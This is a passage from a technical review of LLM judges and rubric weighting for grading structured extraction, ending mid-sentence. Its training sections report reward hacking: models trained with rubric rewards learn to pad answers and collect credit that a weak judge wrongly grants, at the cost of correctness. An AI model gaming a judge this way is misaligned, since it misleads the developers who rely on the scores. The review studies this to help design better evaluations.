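The biomedical results suggest that judging from the document alone is harder than judging with a reference answer. Without reference relations, GPT-4o's counts for JSON answers had a typical error of 1.53 on the chemical and disease texts. GPT-4o-mini, a much cheaper model, had a typical error of 0.73 with the references. Because the models differ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the references, but GPT-4o, the larger model, would normally be expected to do better.

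Seeing the extracted value can also bias a judge toward accepting it. Han and Jalagam had Box's grader check fields from a public set of contracts and correct any mistakes. Checking helped, raising the share of values that matched the reference from 73.3% to 80.5%. But the grader agreed with the original extraction in 86.3% of cases. Since 26.7% of the original values didn't match the reference, it must have accepted at least 48% of those. Some of those values may be correct, because Han and Jalagam found mistakes in the reference data.

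Calculated values are a particular problem for source-based checking. In one of Han and Jalagam's examples, a contract ends 50 days after February 2, 2024, and the model gives the end date as March 24. They present this as correct, but 2024 was a leap year, so the date should be March 23. A judge would have to redo the calculation to notice the error. A judge that flagged every date not printed in the document would also catch it, but would reject correctly calculated dates too. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns of the same problem in medical notes, where a judge that treats every unanchored claim as a hallucination rejects legitimate clinical inferences.

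Goh and Mueller found major errors in the reference answers of every public dataset for structured outputs that they examined. A judge may also apply the reference too strictly. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people checked a judge's verdicts on answers to legal questions. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, or 15% of the answers that people considered right, and wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers. Some of the rejected answers were factually consistent with the reference but less specific.

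Experts also differ in what they accept. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), two physicians graded the same 100 answers about health records. One accepted 13% and the other 26%. The judge accepted 14% and agreed almost perfectly with the stricter physician (kappa 0.957). Measured only against the other physician, the judge would have looked far too strict.

The document is a better basis than a reference for penalizing fabrication, because a reference can contain information that isn't in the document, as at Bayer. A reference is more useful for detecting omissions. A judge can have both, as in the biomedical study, but the rubric then needs a rule for which one prevails when they conflict.

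### One call per field or one per record

Goh and Mueller compared ways of using GPT-4.1-mini to find errors in structured outputs from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The material was financial news, texts with personal information, insurance claims and data tables. They measured how reliably a judge scored wrong fields lower than right ones. A separate call for each field consistently did better than one call for all the fields. They suggest that a single call divides the model's attention among the fields without any indication of which ones need the most.

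Whole-record verdicts also discard most of the useful information. On the texts with personal information, which have 56 possible fields, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but only 46% of complete records. A judge that correctly failed the other 54% would reject records in which nearly every value was right. Penalizing fabrication also requires a count of the values the model invented, which a single verdict on the record doesn't provide.

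Separate calls cost more. Those texts would need 56 calls each, and one company told Goh and Mueller that it hit usage limits when it tried this on financial documents with more than 50 fields. Their method, CONSTRUCT, averages the results of five calls, some about the whole record and some about each field. It outperformed both alternatives. Their employer, Cleanlab, sells this kind of tool, although the code and data are public. They also used only one small judge model, so the advantage of separate calls may be smaller with a stronger one.

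Using the ordinary average of field scores as the record score can hide a serious error. For the invoice with the impossible date, CONSTRUCT gave the four fields scores of 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98. Their ordinary average is 0.54, but their harmonic mean, which low values dominate, is 0.10. CONSTRUCT uses the harmonic mean as one part of its record score.

These results don't determine how many points to deduct for a flagged field. The measure Goh and Mueller used depends only on how the judge ranks the fields. Someone still has to choose the score below which a field counts as an error, and when errors are rare, most flags can be false even if the judge ranks the fields well.

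### How judges behave in use

Agreement studies usually cover outputs that range from very good to very bad, but a developer often has to choose between two similar systems. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues found that every judge they tested correlated poorly with people when the systems were close in quality. The differences between such systems can easily be smaller than the judge's errors.

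A judge can also change after the study. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to the model behind the factual accuracy judge lowered the pass rate from 97% to 11% in one day, although the responses had not become worse. A fabrication penalty tied to that judge would have gone from rarely applying to usually applying. Keeping the same model version avoids this where the provider allows it. Where it doesn't, rerunning the judge on values that people have already checked can reveal a change.

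Agreement studies are least useful for predicting what happens when a system starts adapting to the judge. In Pan and colleagues' system, for example, when the judge scores an extraction below 0.9, a separate call to GPT-5 rewrites the extraction prompt to address the judge's complaints, and the extraction runs again. On the task of matching outlines to procedures, this happened for five of the 50 manuals. Most of the complaints were about incomplete text, and Pan and colleagues found that many of them were false, so the system was partly correcting faults that didn't exist. All five scores rose, by 0.15 on average, but the same judge gave the new scores.

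Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes (2026), in *DTScribe*, advise against using judges to refine extractions in their setting, where models with around 20 billion parameters fill in descriptions of industrial systems. Training a model against a judge gives it many more chances to exploit the judge's errors than rewriting a few prompts does. The trained model may return values unlike any in the original sample, so a kappa measured before training may no longer apply.

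## Experiments on the weights and order of criteria

A rubric can put correctness first and still produce a ranking that depends mostly on something else. To test for this, researchers change the criteria, their weights or their order and see how the scores for the same outputs change. Most of these experiments used open-ended material such as chat answers, essays and summaries, and none focused on extraction. Weights combine scores in the same way for any kind of output, but the effects may be larger or smaller for extraction.

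### The judge's own priorities

LLM judges often agree on how two answers differ but weigh those differences differently. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026), 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. When two judges picked different overall winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges with severe position bias. In one case, 19 judges all rated the same workout plan as more specific but split 11 to 8 on which plan was better.

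Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute influenced each judge's choices. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Different priorities don't explain every disagreement, though. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With a reference answer, judges should find it easier to agree on the accuracy of a contract date than on that of a chat answer.

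Naming criteria in the prompt doesn't set their weights. For four judges, Cao and colleagues selected the six attributes that best predicted a set of reference preferences. They compared listing the six in a rubric with having a program combine the judge's separate verdicts on them, using weights fitted to the preferences. The program's results matched the preferences more often than the rubric's for three judges and 0.07 percentage points less often for the fourth. With Qwen3.5-4B, the rubric improved accuracy but moved the judge's estimated weights further from the target. The rubrics didn't specify how important each criterion was, so the experiment didn't test an instruction like "Judge correctness first".

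A judge's overall verdict may also depend only weakly on the grades it gives on individual criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites measurements in which these grades explained from 10% (DeepSeek-R1-32B) to 74% (GPT-4o-mini) of the variation in overall verdicts. This problem disappears if a program calculates the overall score from the grades.

Xie, Gwizdz and Feng (2025), in *Prompting a Weighting Mechanism into LLM-as-a-Judge in Two-Step*, made an early attempt to state priorities in the prompt. They were concerned about judges that reject an answer for omitting a release date when the user only wanted to know about a feature. Their prompt divides the facts in the reference answer into three groups. Critical facts answer the question directly, supporting facts add context, and trivial facts can be left out without penalty.

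The test of the prompt used 192 questions about the documentation of the software company Databricks. Without the prompt, a customized GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.9% of the answers. Five other models judged the same answers with the prompt and agreed with people on 88.5% to 95.8%. No model judged the answers both with and without the prompt, so some of the improvement may come from the change of model. The prompt also makes judges more lenient, which alone would have raised agreement if the original judge's mistakes were mostly rejections of good answers.

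The prompt also allows facts that aren't in the reference, which is a more serious weakness for extraction. A judge following it could accept output B's invented notice period and liability cap. Sorting by importance is still useful, but a schema's author can do it in advance, for example by marking the parties and the price as critical and the title as trivial. A program can then apply the weights.

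### Comparing criteria two at a time

Yang and colleagues give an example in which equal weights let a wrong answer about the capital of France win on style. To calculate better weights, they propose Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting. The method gives a language model the user's request, the whole rubric and two of its criteria, and the model picks the criterion that should carry more weight, or neither. The model does this for every pair, in both display orders, and a preference counts only if both orders give the same result.

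The results go into a matrix. If one criterion is more important than another, its entry is a fixed ratio, such as 3, and the reverse entry is 1/3. If neither is more important, both entries are 1. For the specimen rubric's order of correctness, relevance and coverage, a ratio of 3 gives:

| | Correctness | Relevance | Coverage | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.584 |
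| Relevance | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.281 |
| Coverage | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.135 |

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of positive weights whose proportions stay the same when multiplied by the matrix. For correctness, the multiplication gives 0.584 + 3 × 0.281 + 3 × 0.135, or about 1.83, which is 3.14 times the original 0.584. The other two weights grow by the same factor, which is the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

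The largest eigenvalue also measures how consistent the comparisons are. For three criteria, it is exactly 3 when they are perfectly consistent. If correctness is three times as important as relevance, and relevance three times as important as coverage, then correctness should be nine times as important as coverage. The matrix has 3 for that comparison, so it is slightly inconsistent. If coverage were instead rated three times as important as correctness, the comparisons would be circular, the eigenvalue would rise to 4.33, and all three weights would be equal.

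To measure inconsistency, Yang and colleagues subtract the number of criteria from the eigenvalue, divide by one less than the number of criteria, and compare the result with the average for random matrices. If the inconsistency is above a threshold, the model is shown its earlier decisions and reasons and repeats every comparison. The new matrix replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

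The choice of ratio determines whether the top criterion outweighs the others combined. Suppose the rubric for the question about France has three yes-or-no criteria: the right capital, a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, a wrong answer that has the heading and closing gets two-thirds of the points, and a correct answer that has neither gets one-third. If the right capital counts three times as much as each of the other criteria, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer wins. With a ratio of 2, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the two answers tie.

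In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 compared the criteria and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite decided whether each answer met each one. All the weighting methods used the same verdicts, so only the weights differed. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the benchmark's preferred answer scored higher, with half credit for ties. "Assigned directly" means that GPT-4.1 weighted all the criteria at once.

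| Benchmark | Equal weights | Assigned directly | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 76.2 |

On average, pairwise comparison beat equal weights by 2.6 percentage points, while directly assigned weights beat them by only 0.2. Making all the comparisons in one call reduced accuracy on JudgeBench to 75.8%, slightly below equal weights.

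Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may make the method look better than it is. But on the four benchmarks where they varied the ratio, every value they tried from 2 upward beat the best competing method on average. The gains were often smaller when other models judged the answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, accuracy on ResearchQA fell slightly, from 58.3% to 58.0%.

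The method should need fewer model calls for extraction than for chat. Weighting twenty criteria takes 380 calls, and each new chat question needs new weights. In extraction, one set of weights can serve every contract that uses the same schema. However, the weights can't reflect whether a lawyer or a payment system will use the record unless the prompt includes that information. With only a few criteria, the people who will use the records could make the comparisons themselves. Yang and colleagues suggest using experts' comparisons in specialized fields.

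### Weight times gap

A criterion's weight isn't the same as its influence on the ranking. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that influence also depends on how differently the judge scores outputs that meet the criterion and outputs that don't. Let *a* be the judge's average score for outputs that fail a criterion, and let *g* be the gap between that average and the average for outputs that meet it. An individual score is then

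score = a + g × met + noise

where "met" is 1 if the output really meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. In a weighted sum, the criterion with weight *w* contributes

w × a + w × g × met + w × noise

The term w × a is the same for every output, so it can't affect the ranking. Meeting the criterion therefore raises the total by w × g on average. In this constructed example, correctness has the larger weight but coverage has more influence:

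| Criterion | Weight | Average if met | Average if not met | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Coverage | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

Coverage has 40% of the weight and 64% of the influence. Correctness would need more than 73% of the weight to have more influence than coverage. A pattern like this is plausible for extraction because a judge can immediately see an empty field but may not notice a wrong date.

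For yes-or-no verdicts, the gap depends only on the judge's error rates. A judge that passes 95% of sound values and 10% of fabricated ones has a gap of 0.85. If it passes 96% of sound values and 75% of fabricated ones, the gap is 0.21, so the same fabrication penalty has about a quarter of the effect. When a program scores some fields and a judge scores others, as in *CroissantMiner*, the program's fields may have more influence than their weights suggest because the program makes fewer mistakes.

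Fan and colleagues measured the gaps on PointRubric, a dataset with labels showing whether each answer meets each criterion. Their judges scored a criterion by how much more probable "Yes" was than "No", on a logarithmic scale. Mistral-7B's gaps averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. Fan and colleagues then rescaled the scores to make every criterion's gap the same, using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. This made the rankings worse. The share of groups with every answer in the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26% with Mistral-7B and from 84.89% to 79.14% with the stronger Qwen3.6-27B.

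They attribute this to noise, which rescaling magnifies along with the gap. Rescaling a gap of 0.30 to 1 multiplies the noise by 3.3, while rescaling a gap of 0.80 to 1 multiplies it by only 1.25. The criteria on which the judge is least decisive therefore become the noisiest part of the total.

Unequal gaps can also help, because the better answer sometimes meets the criteria with the larger gaps. Mistral-7B's scores correctly ordered 99.00% of pairs where the imbalance favored the better answer, and 86.44% of pairs where it favored the worse one.

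Fan and colleagues therefore limit extreme scores instead of equalizing the gaps. For each group of competing answers, they split all the scores into a low cluster and a high cluster and find the median of each. They raise scores below the lower median to the lower median, and reduce scores above the upper median to the upper median. No single criterion can then separate two answers by more than the distance between the medians. This clipping raised the share of fully correct rankings on PointRubric to 77.22% with Mistral-7B and 85.37% with Qwen3.6-27B. Most of the benefit came from the upper limit. Across all the main tests, clipping at both ends ranked 1,007 of 1,964 groups correctly, and clipping only at the top ranked 1,004.

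They also tested whether stated weights improve the ranking. PointRubric gives hard criteria a weight of 3 and soft criteria a weight of 1, and the correct ranking in this test used the same weights. Even so, applying them to the judges' scores raised the share of fully correct rankings above that of equal weights in only four of ten settings. The share fell in four settings and did not change in two, and most changes were below one percentage point. Weights learned from labeled examples did better than equal weights in nine of the ten settings.

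Another proposal is to give less weight to uncertain verdicts. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) objects that equal weights let an uncertain verdict count as much as a confident one, even though tone, for example, is harder to judge than length. For extraction, this could conflict with the rubric's priorities, because correctness would lose weight if the judge were less sure about it than about whether a field is filled. A developer with a few hundred human-checked values can instead measure each criterion's gap and adjust the weights, although a very small gap is a reason to find a better judge for that criterion.

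### The order of criteria and score levels

The order of a rubric's criteria can change the grades even if the wording stays the same. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open-weight judges score stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, with all the criteria in one prompt. They rotated the list so that each criterion appeared equally often in every position. They ran one test for each combination of judge and criterion, and position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of the 60.

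On a 5-point scale, a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions differed by 0.21 to 0.53 points on average, depending on the judge and the material. The largest difference was 0.80. The pattern also varied by judge. Qwen3.5-9B's scores for story engagement, for example, were 0.52 points above their average when that criterion came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth.

Listing correctness first may therefore change how strictly the judge grades it, but doesn't give it more weight. If the judge scores every output half a point higher on correctness, the ranking by weighted sum stays the same, but more outputs pass a gate that requires 4 out of 5. If only some outputs score higher, the ranking can change too, especially when correctness has most of the weight.

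A separate call for each criterion avoids this effect. It also reduces the risk of a halo effect, where a good impression on one criterion raises the grades on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for its main results partly for this reason. People show halo effects too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared LLM judges with two human raters on two essay sets, and on each set no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible human. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds that checking several criteria together trades accuracy for efficiency.

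Even with separate calls, the order of the score levels can affect the result. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues had the judges give a single score from 1 to 5 and rearranged the descriptions of the five levels. Each level appeared twice in each position over ten orderings, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. For news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to 20% for both.

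To see whether this affects which answer wins, they averaged the scores over the ten orderings and compared the averages with scores from ten runs in the usual order. The top candidate among four changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Bias may not be the only cause, because even GPT-OSS-120B's top choice changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Repeated runs in one order give nearly the same whole number each time, while an average over different orders can be a fraction, so some of the changes may come from breaking ties.

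A few random orders provide most of the benefit. Averaging scores over three orders achieved 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, and five achieved 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times achieved only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. But reordering the score levels significantly improved agreement in only eight of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for judges with a strong bias. Reordering the criteria did so in six of 12.

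Changing the prompt helped less. Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced the bias by about 1%, but writing the levels as continuous prose increased it by 21%. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends listing the levels from highest to lowest or labeling them with letters or Roman numerals. No single order is likely to suit every judge, because some favor the first position and others the last.

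Xu and colleagues didn't test the newest commercial models. The effects are probably smaller when a judge compares a date or a contract number with a reference answer, which leaves little room for interpretation. Verdicts such as "partially correct" seem more prone to bias. Switching to yes-or-no verdicts doesn't reliably fix this, since five of the six judges had their lowest bias with three or five levels. Scoring a sample of extractions in three to five random orders would show whether a particular rubric and judge produce this bias.

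### Criteria that count the same thing twice

Overlapping criteria give a property more weight than the rubric's author intended. In another example from Yang and colleagues, one answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours, but a less informative answer scores higher under equal weights because its recommendation satisfies three criteria that measure nearly the same thing.

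The same can happen in the contract example. With equal weights on correctness and coverage, B wins with 0.90, and A and C both score 0.875. Suppose the rubric adds relevance as a third equal criterion, but the judge gives every output the same grade for relevance as for correctness. This unintentionally gives correctness two-thirds of the weight. A rises to 0.917 and wins, C stays at 0.875 and B falls to 0.867.

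To prevent overlap between criteria, *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) has rubric writers put each factual claim in exactly one criterion. For existing rubrics, *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* suggests removing a criterion and checking whether anything changes apart from the distribution of points. If not, the criterion is redundant. "Valid JSON" and "has required keys" pass this test because a record can be valid JSON but lack required keys.

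*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than no rubric at all. GPT-4o picked the better answer in 55.6% of pairs from JudgeBench without a rubric, but in only 42.9% with criteria that a model had written from the question alone. Overlap was only one of several possible flaws in those criteria.

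Their method breaks broad criteria into narrower ones, removes redundant or misleading ones, and reduces the weight of criteria whose verdicts tend to agree. If two of three criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is independent, the formula gives weights of about 30%, 30% and 40%. This corrects only part of the double counting, because the correlated pair still has 60% of the weight. On JudgeBench, the improved rubrics reached 70.0% with equal weights, 72.4% with weights from a language model and 73.3% with the correlation-based weights. The method was also the best competitor in Yang and colleagues' tests, with an average gain of 1.7 points over equal weights.

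Correlation between verdicts is a risky basis for weighting extraction criteria. When a contract is easy to read, a model may get both the price and the governing law right, so the two verdicts often agree even though they check different facts. Reducing their weights would make these fields count less just because they are easy or hard in the same documents. A person reading the criteria can see which ones overlap in meaning.

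*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) defends some overlap between criteria. Its method generates criteria from several roles and removes only exact duplicates, on the grounds that similar criteria from different roles may indicate that something is important. That reasoning assumes the criteria were produced independently. When one person writes the rubric, as with the specimen, a repeated criterion is more likely to be an oversight, and an explicit weight expresses importance more clearly.

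### Splitting a rubric into parts

More criteria and tuned weights don't always make a judge more accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, 2026) compared ways of using a rubric to score essays, biology answers, attempts to order DNA and responses to harmful requests. The simplest method gave the judge the whole rubric in one call and asked for one score. Another had a model split the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, then used an algorithm to tune their weights on 85 synthetic responses.

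The split version consistently did worse than simpler methods. This may be partly because weights that suit the synthetic responses may not suit real ones. An essay's overall grade may also depend on how its qualities work together, which scoring subcriteria separately can miss.

Extraction is different because the schema already divides the record into separate facts. The closest method Dev and colleagues tested gives a yes-or-no verdict on each required item, one at a time, on tasks such as biology questions with up to 22 items. It had no consistent advantage over a single call, although they think it may help with small models or long lists. Separate calls did help Goh and Mueller's small judge. For a short schema and a strong judge, a single call that returns a verdict for each field is still worth testing before paying for separate calls.

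## Training experiments on coverage rewards and fabrication penalties

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. Training exposes rubric flaws that ordinary grading can miss, because a model that produces thousands of outputs and learns to repeat the high-scoring ones is likely to find any easy way to earn points. Most of the experiments train models to write long answers, mainly to medical questions, but two train them to extract information.

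### Group-relative training

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high score, or reward. Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model produces a group of outputs, often 8 or 16, and a judge or a program scores each one. The training program then calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the output's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

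Suppose outputs A, B and C from the contract example form a group, and the reward is the average of correctness and coverage. The last two columns deduct another 0.05 for each fabricated value.

| Output | Reward | Advantage | Reward with deduction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.875 | −0.71 | 0.875 | +0.71 |
| B | 0.90 | +1.41 | 0.80 | −1.41 |
| C | 0.875 | −0.71 | 0.875 | +0.71 |

B leads by only 0.025 in the first version, but it would have the same advantage if it led by 0.5. A slight flaw in a reward can therefore greatly affect training.

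Shifting or rescaling all the scores in a group doesn't change the advantages. Subtracting penalties and crediting avoided faults therefore train a model the same way, as long as no score reaches a floor or a ceiling. If every output in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### What a coverage-heavy rubric teaches

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 scientific ones. Each question had its own rubric. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training, checked the results. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

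With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the weak judge's new credits at first and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern when trained with the weak judge.

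The judges made three kinds of error, in similar proportions:

- They passed a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them (36%).
- They gave credit for content that the answer implied or left out (35%).
- They accepted a related idea, or a mention of the general topic, instead of the specific claim (29%).

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix was nearly the same.

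In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested the second kind of error directly. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that a particular criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the criteria it had passed before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini still passed 69.8%.

One such error can reverse an output's advantage. If a right value earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, A, B and C all score 6, so the group has no effect on training. If the judge accepts C's wrong effective date, C scores 8 and gets an advantage of +1.41. The model then learns to give the signing date as the effective date.

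Fan and Yoon have the judge score whether an answer meets a criterion, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three scores. Their full method improved accuracy on medical research questions by 6 to 20 percentage points over GRPO with a fixed rubric and judge. It also revises the criteria, adds a question-answering test and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often fails, so the improvement isn't due to the lowest-score rule alone. It limits the weight changes so that an optional criterion can't outweigh an essential one of the same kind.

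A better judge doesn't fix a poor rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the model trained on medical questions with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

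| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics probably explains this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the total weight was on presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, such as a list of symptoms. Only 8.6% was on absence-based criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding something, such as a false statement. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. During training, answers became nearly three times as long. The share of presence-based criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

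Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational, because they didn't change the mix of criteria and train again. They also trained each configuration only once. Quality fell less on questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark where absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the rubric weight. The researchers treat this as consistent with their explanation, but HealthBench's criteria can't have caused the smaller decline, because the model had trained on the original rubrics in both cases and the quality ratings didn't use a rubric.

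The number of false claims tended to rise as answers met more presence-based criteria, but the proportion of claims that were false did not. The trained model therefore seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

### Heavier weights or a different formula

The simplest remedy is to give absence-based criteria more weight. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Eat Your Precision* with the same small model and medical questions, using a language model to raise the weights. The trained model's answers beat the untrained model's in 8.5% of comparisons, up from 3.1% with the original weights. The win rate was still very low, and precision fell slightly. Heavier weights strengthen only the penalties already in the rubric. Adding two general criteria, one against padding and one against false claims, gave a win rate of 4.3%.

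Their own reward, FORK, checks every sentence. Precision is the share of sentences that are both factually correct and necessary, and coverage is the weighted share of criteria met. The reward is the F-beta score:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage ÷ (β² × precision + coverage)

The sentences that address a criterion split one point equally, so if five sentences address the same criterion, each gets 0.2 from it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total from all criteria reaches a threshold that the judge sets. Repetition can lower precision because it reduces each sentence's share.

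| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6% | 46.6% | n/a | 2,432 |
| Standard coverage reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Heavier absence-based weights | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

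The paper's abstract gives the improvement over the original coverage reward as 10.6% to 68.0%. However, the 10.6% is the improvement over OnlineRubrics, a method that adds new criteria during training, so the improvement over the original reward is larger.

A reward based only on whether a judge prefers the new answer to the untrained model's had almost the same win rate as FORK, but its coverage was five percentage points lower. FORK's clearest benefit is therefore retaining more coverage. With β = 1.25, FORK had the same coverage as the standard reward, 35.8%, and a precision of 49.0%. Raising β to 2 lowered precision to 43.6% without improving coverage.

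Ryu and colleagues also tried the ordinary average of precision and coverage. Precision rose to 55.3%, but coverage fell to 26.2%, because a high score on one measure could make up for a low score on the other, an effect that the F-beta score limits.

### Criteria that pass or fail together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum itself, because easy points can make up for missing the one decision that matters. Its method, ProRubric, uses two to five dimensions per rubric. A dimension passes only if the answer meets all its criteria and doesn't trigger its failure clause. The reward is then

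reward = weight of the dimensions passed ÷ weight of all dimensions

Under this rule, the value of meeting one criterion depends on the others in its dimension. Suppose a dimension has 40% of the weight and four criteria. If the other three each have an independent 50% chance of being met, meeting the fourth adds 0.4 × 0.5³, or 0.05, to the expected reward. If they each have a 90% chance, meeting the fourth adds 0.29.

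The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with three runs for each reward. The table shows average scores out of 100 for appropriateness, which is based on physicians' criteria not used in training, and for coverage of each question's own criteria.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
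| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One judge score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost under the weighted sum. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered only about one point, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Even with ProRubric, appropriateness stayed far below the untrained model's, and answers were still about three times as long as before training.

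The evidence for failure clauses is weaker, because the 2.3 points they added are within the variation between training runs. A judge that read the whole rubric and gave one score did as well as ProRubric, so strict pass-or-fail groups may not be necessary. Putting everything in a single pass-or-fail group lowered coverage to 33.5 and left about two-thirds of the GRPO groups with identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. A gate that rejects a whole extraction for one fabricated value could have the same problem early in training, when most outputs fail.

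The paper also describes an inexpensive test to run before training, in which the researchers edited 300 of the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Adding an unnecessary high-risk medical test raised the score by 0.3 under the weighted sum and lowered it by 5.8 under ProRubric. A developer can easily run the same test for extraction by adding an invented liability cap to one copy of a correct record, deleting a correct value from another copy, and checking whether the reward falls by the intended amounts.

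### Precision as a multiplier

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-support agent to answer questions about a referral program. Precision is the share of the agent's factual claims supported by its retrieved documents and customer records. Coverage is the share of a human operator's claims that the agent's answer includes. Operators could see records that the agent couldn't, so an automated check first compared 8,680 operator claims with the agent's sources and fully verified 74.8% of them.

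The team compared four rewards. The hallucination rate is the share of text answers that GPT-5.5 flagged for an unsupported claim, a contradiction of the evidence or a broken response rule. The last two columns show how often the agent addressed the customer's need and how often it gave a text answer instead of asking a question or handing over the conversation.

| Reward | Hallucination rate | Need addressed | Text answers |
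|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| F1, all operator claims | 39.1% | 72.6% | 81.2% |
| F1, verified claims only | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |

Rewarding only coverage gave the agent no reason to avoid unsupported additions. Rewarding only precision reduced hallucinations, but the agent gave fewer text answers and addressed fewer needs. Rewarding F1 gave results between the two.

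Stoianov and colleagues eventually replaced F1 with

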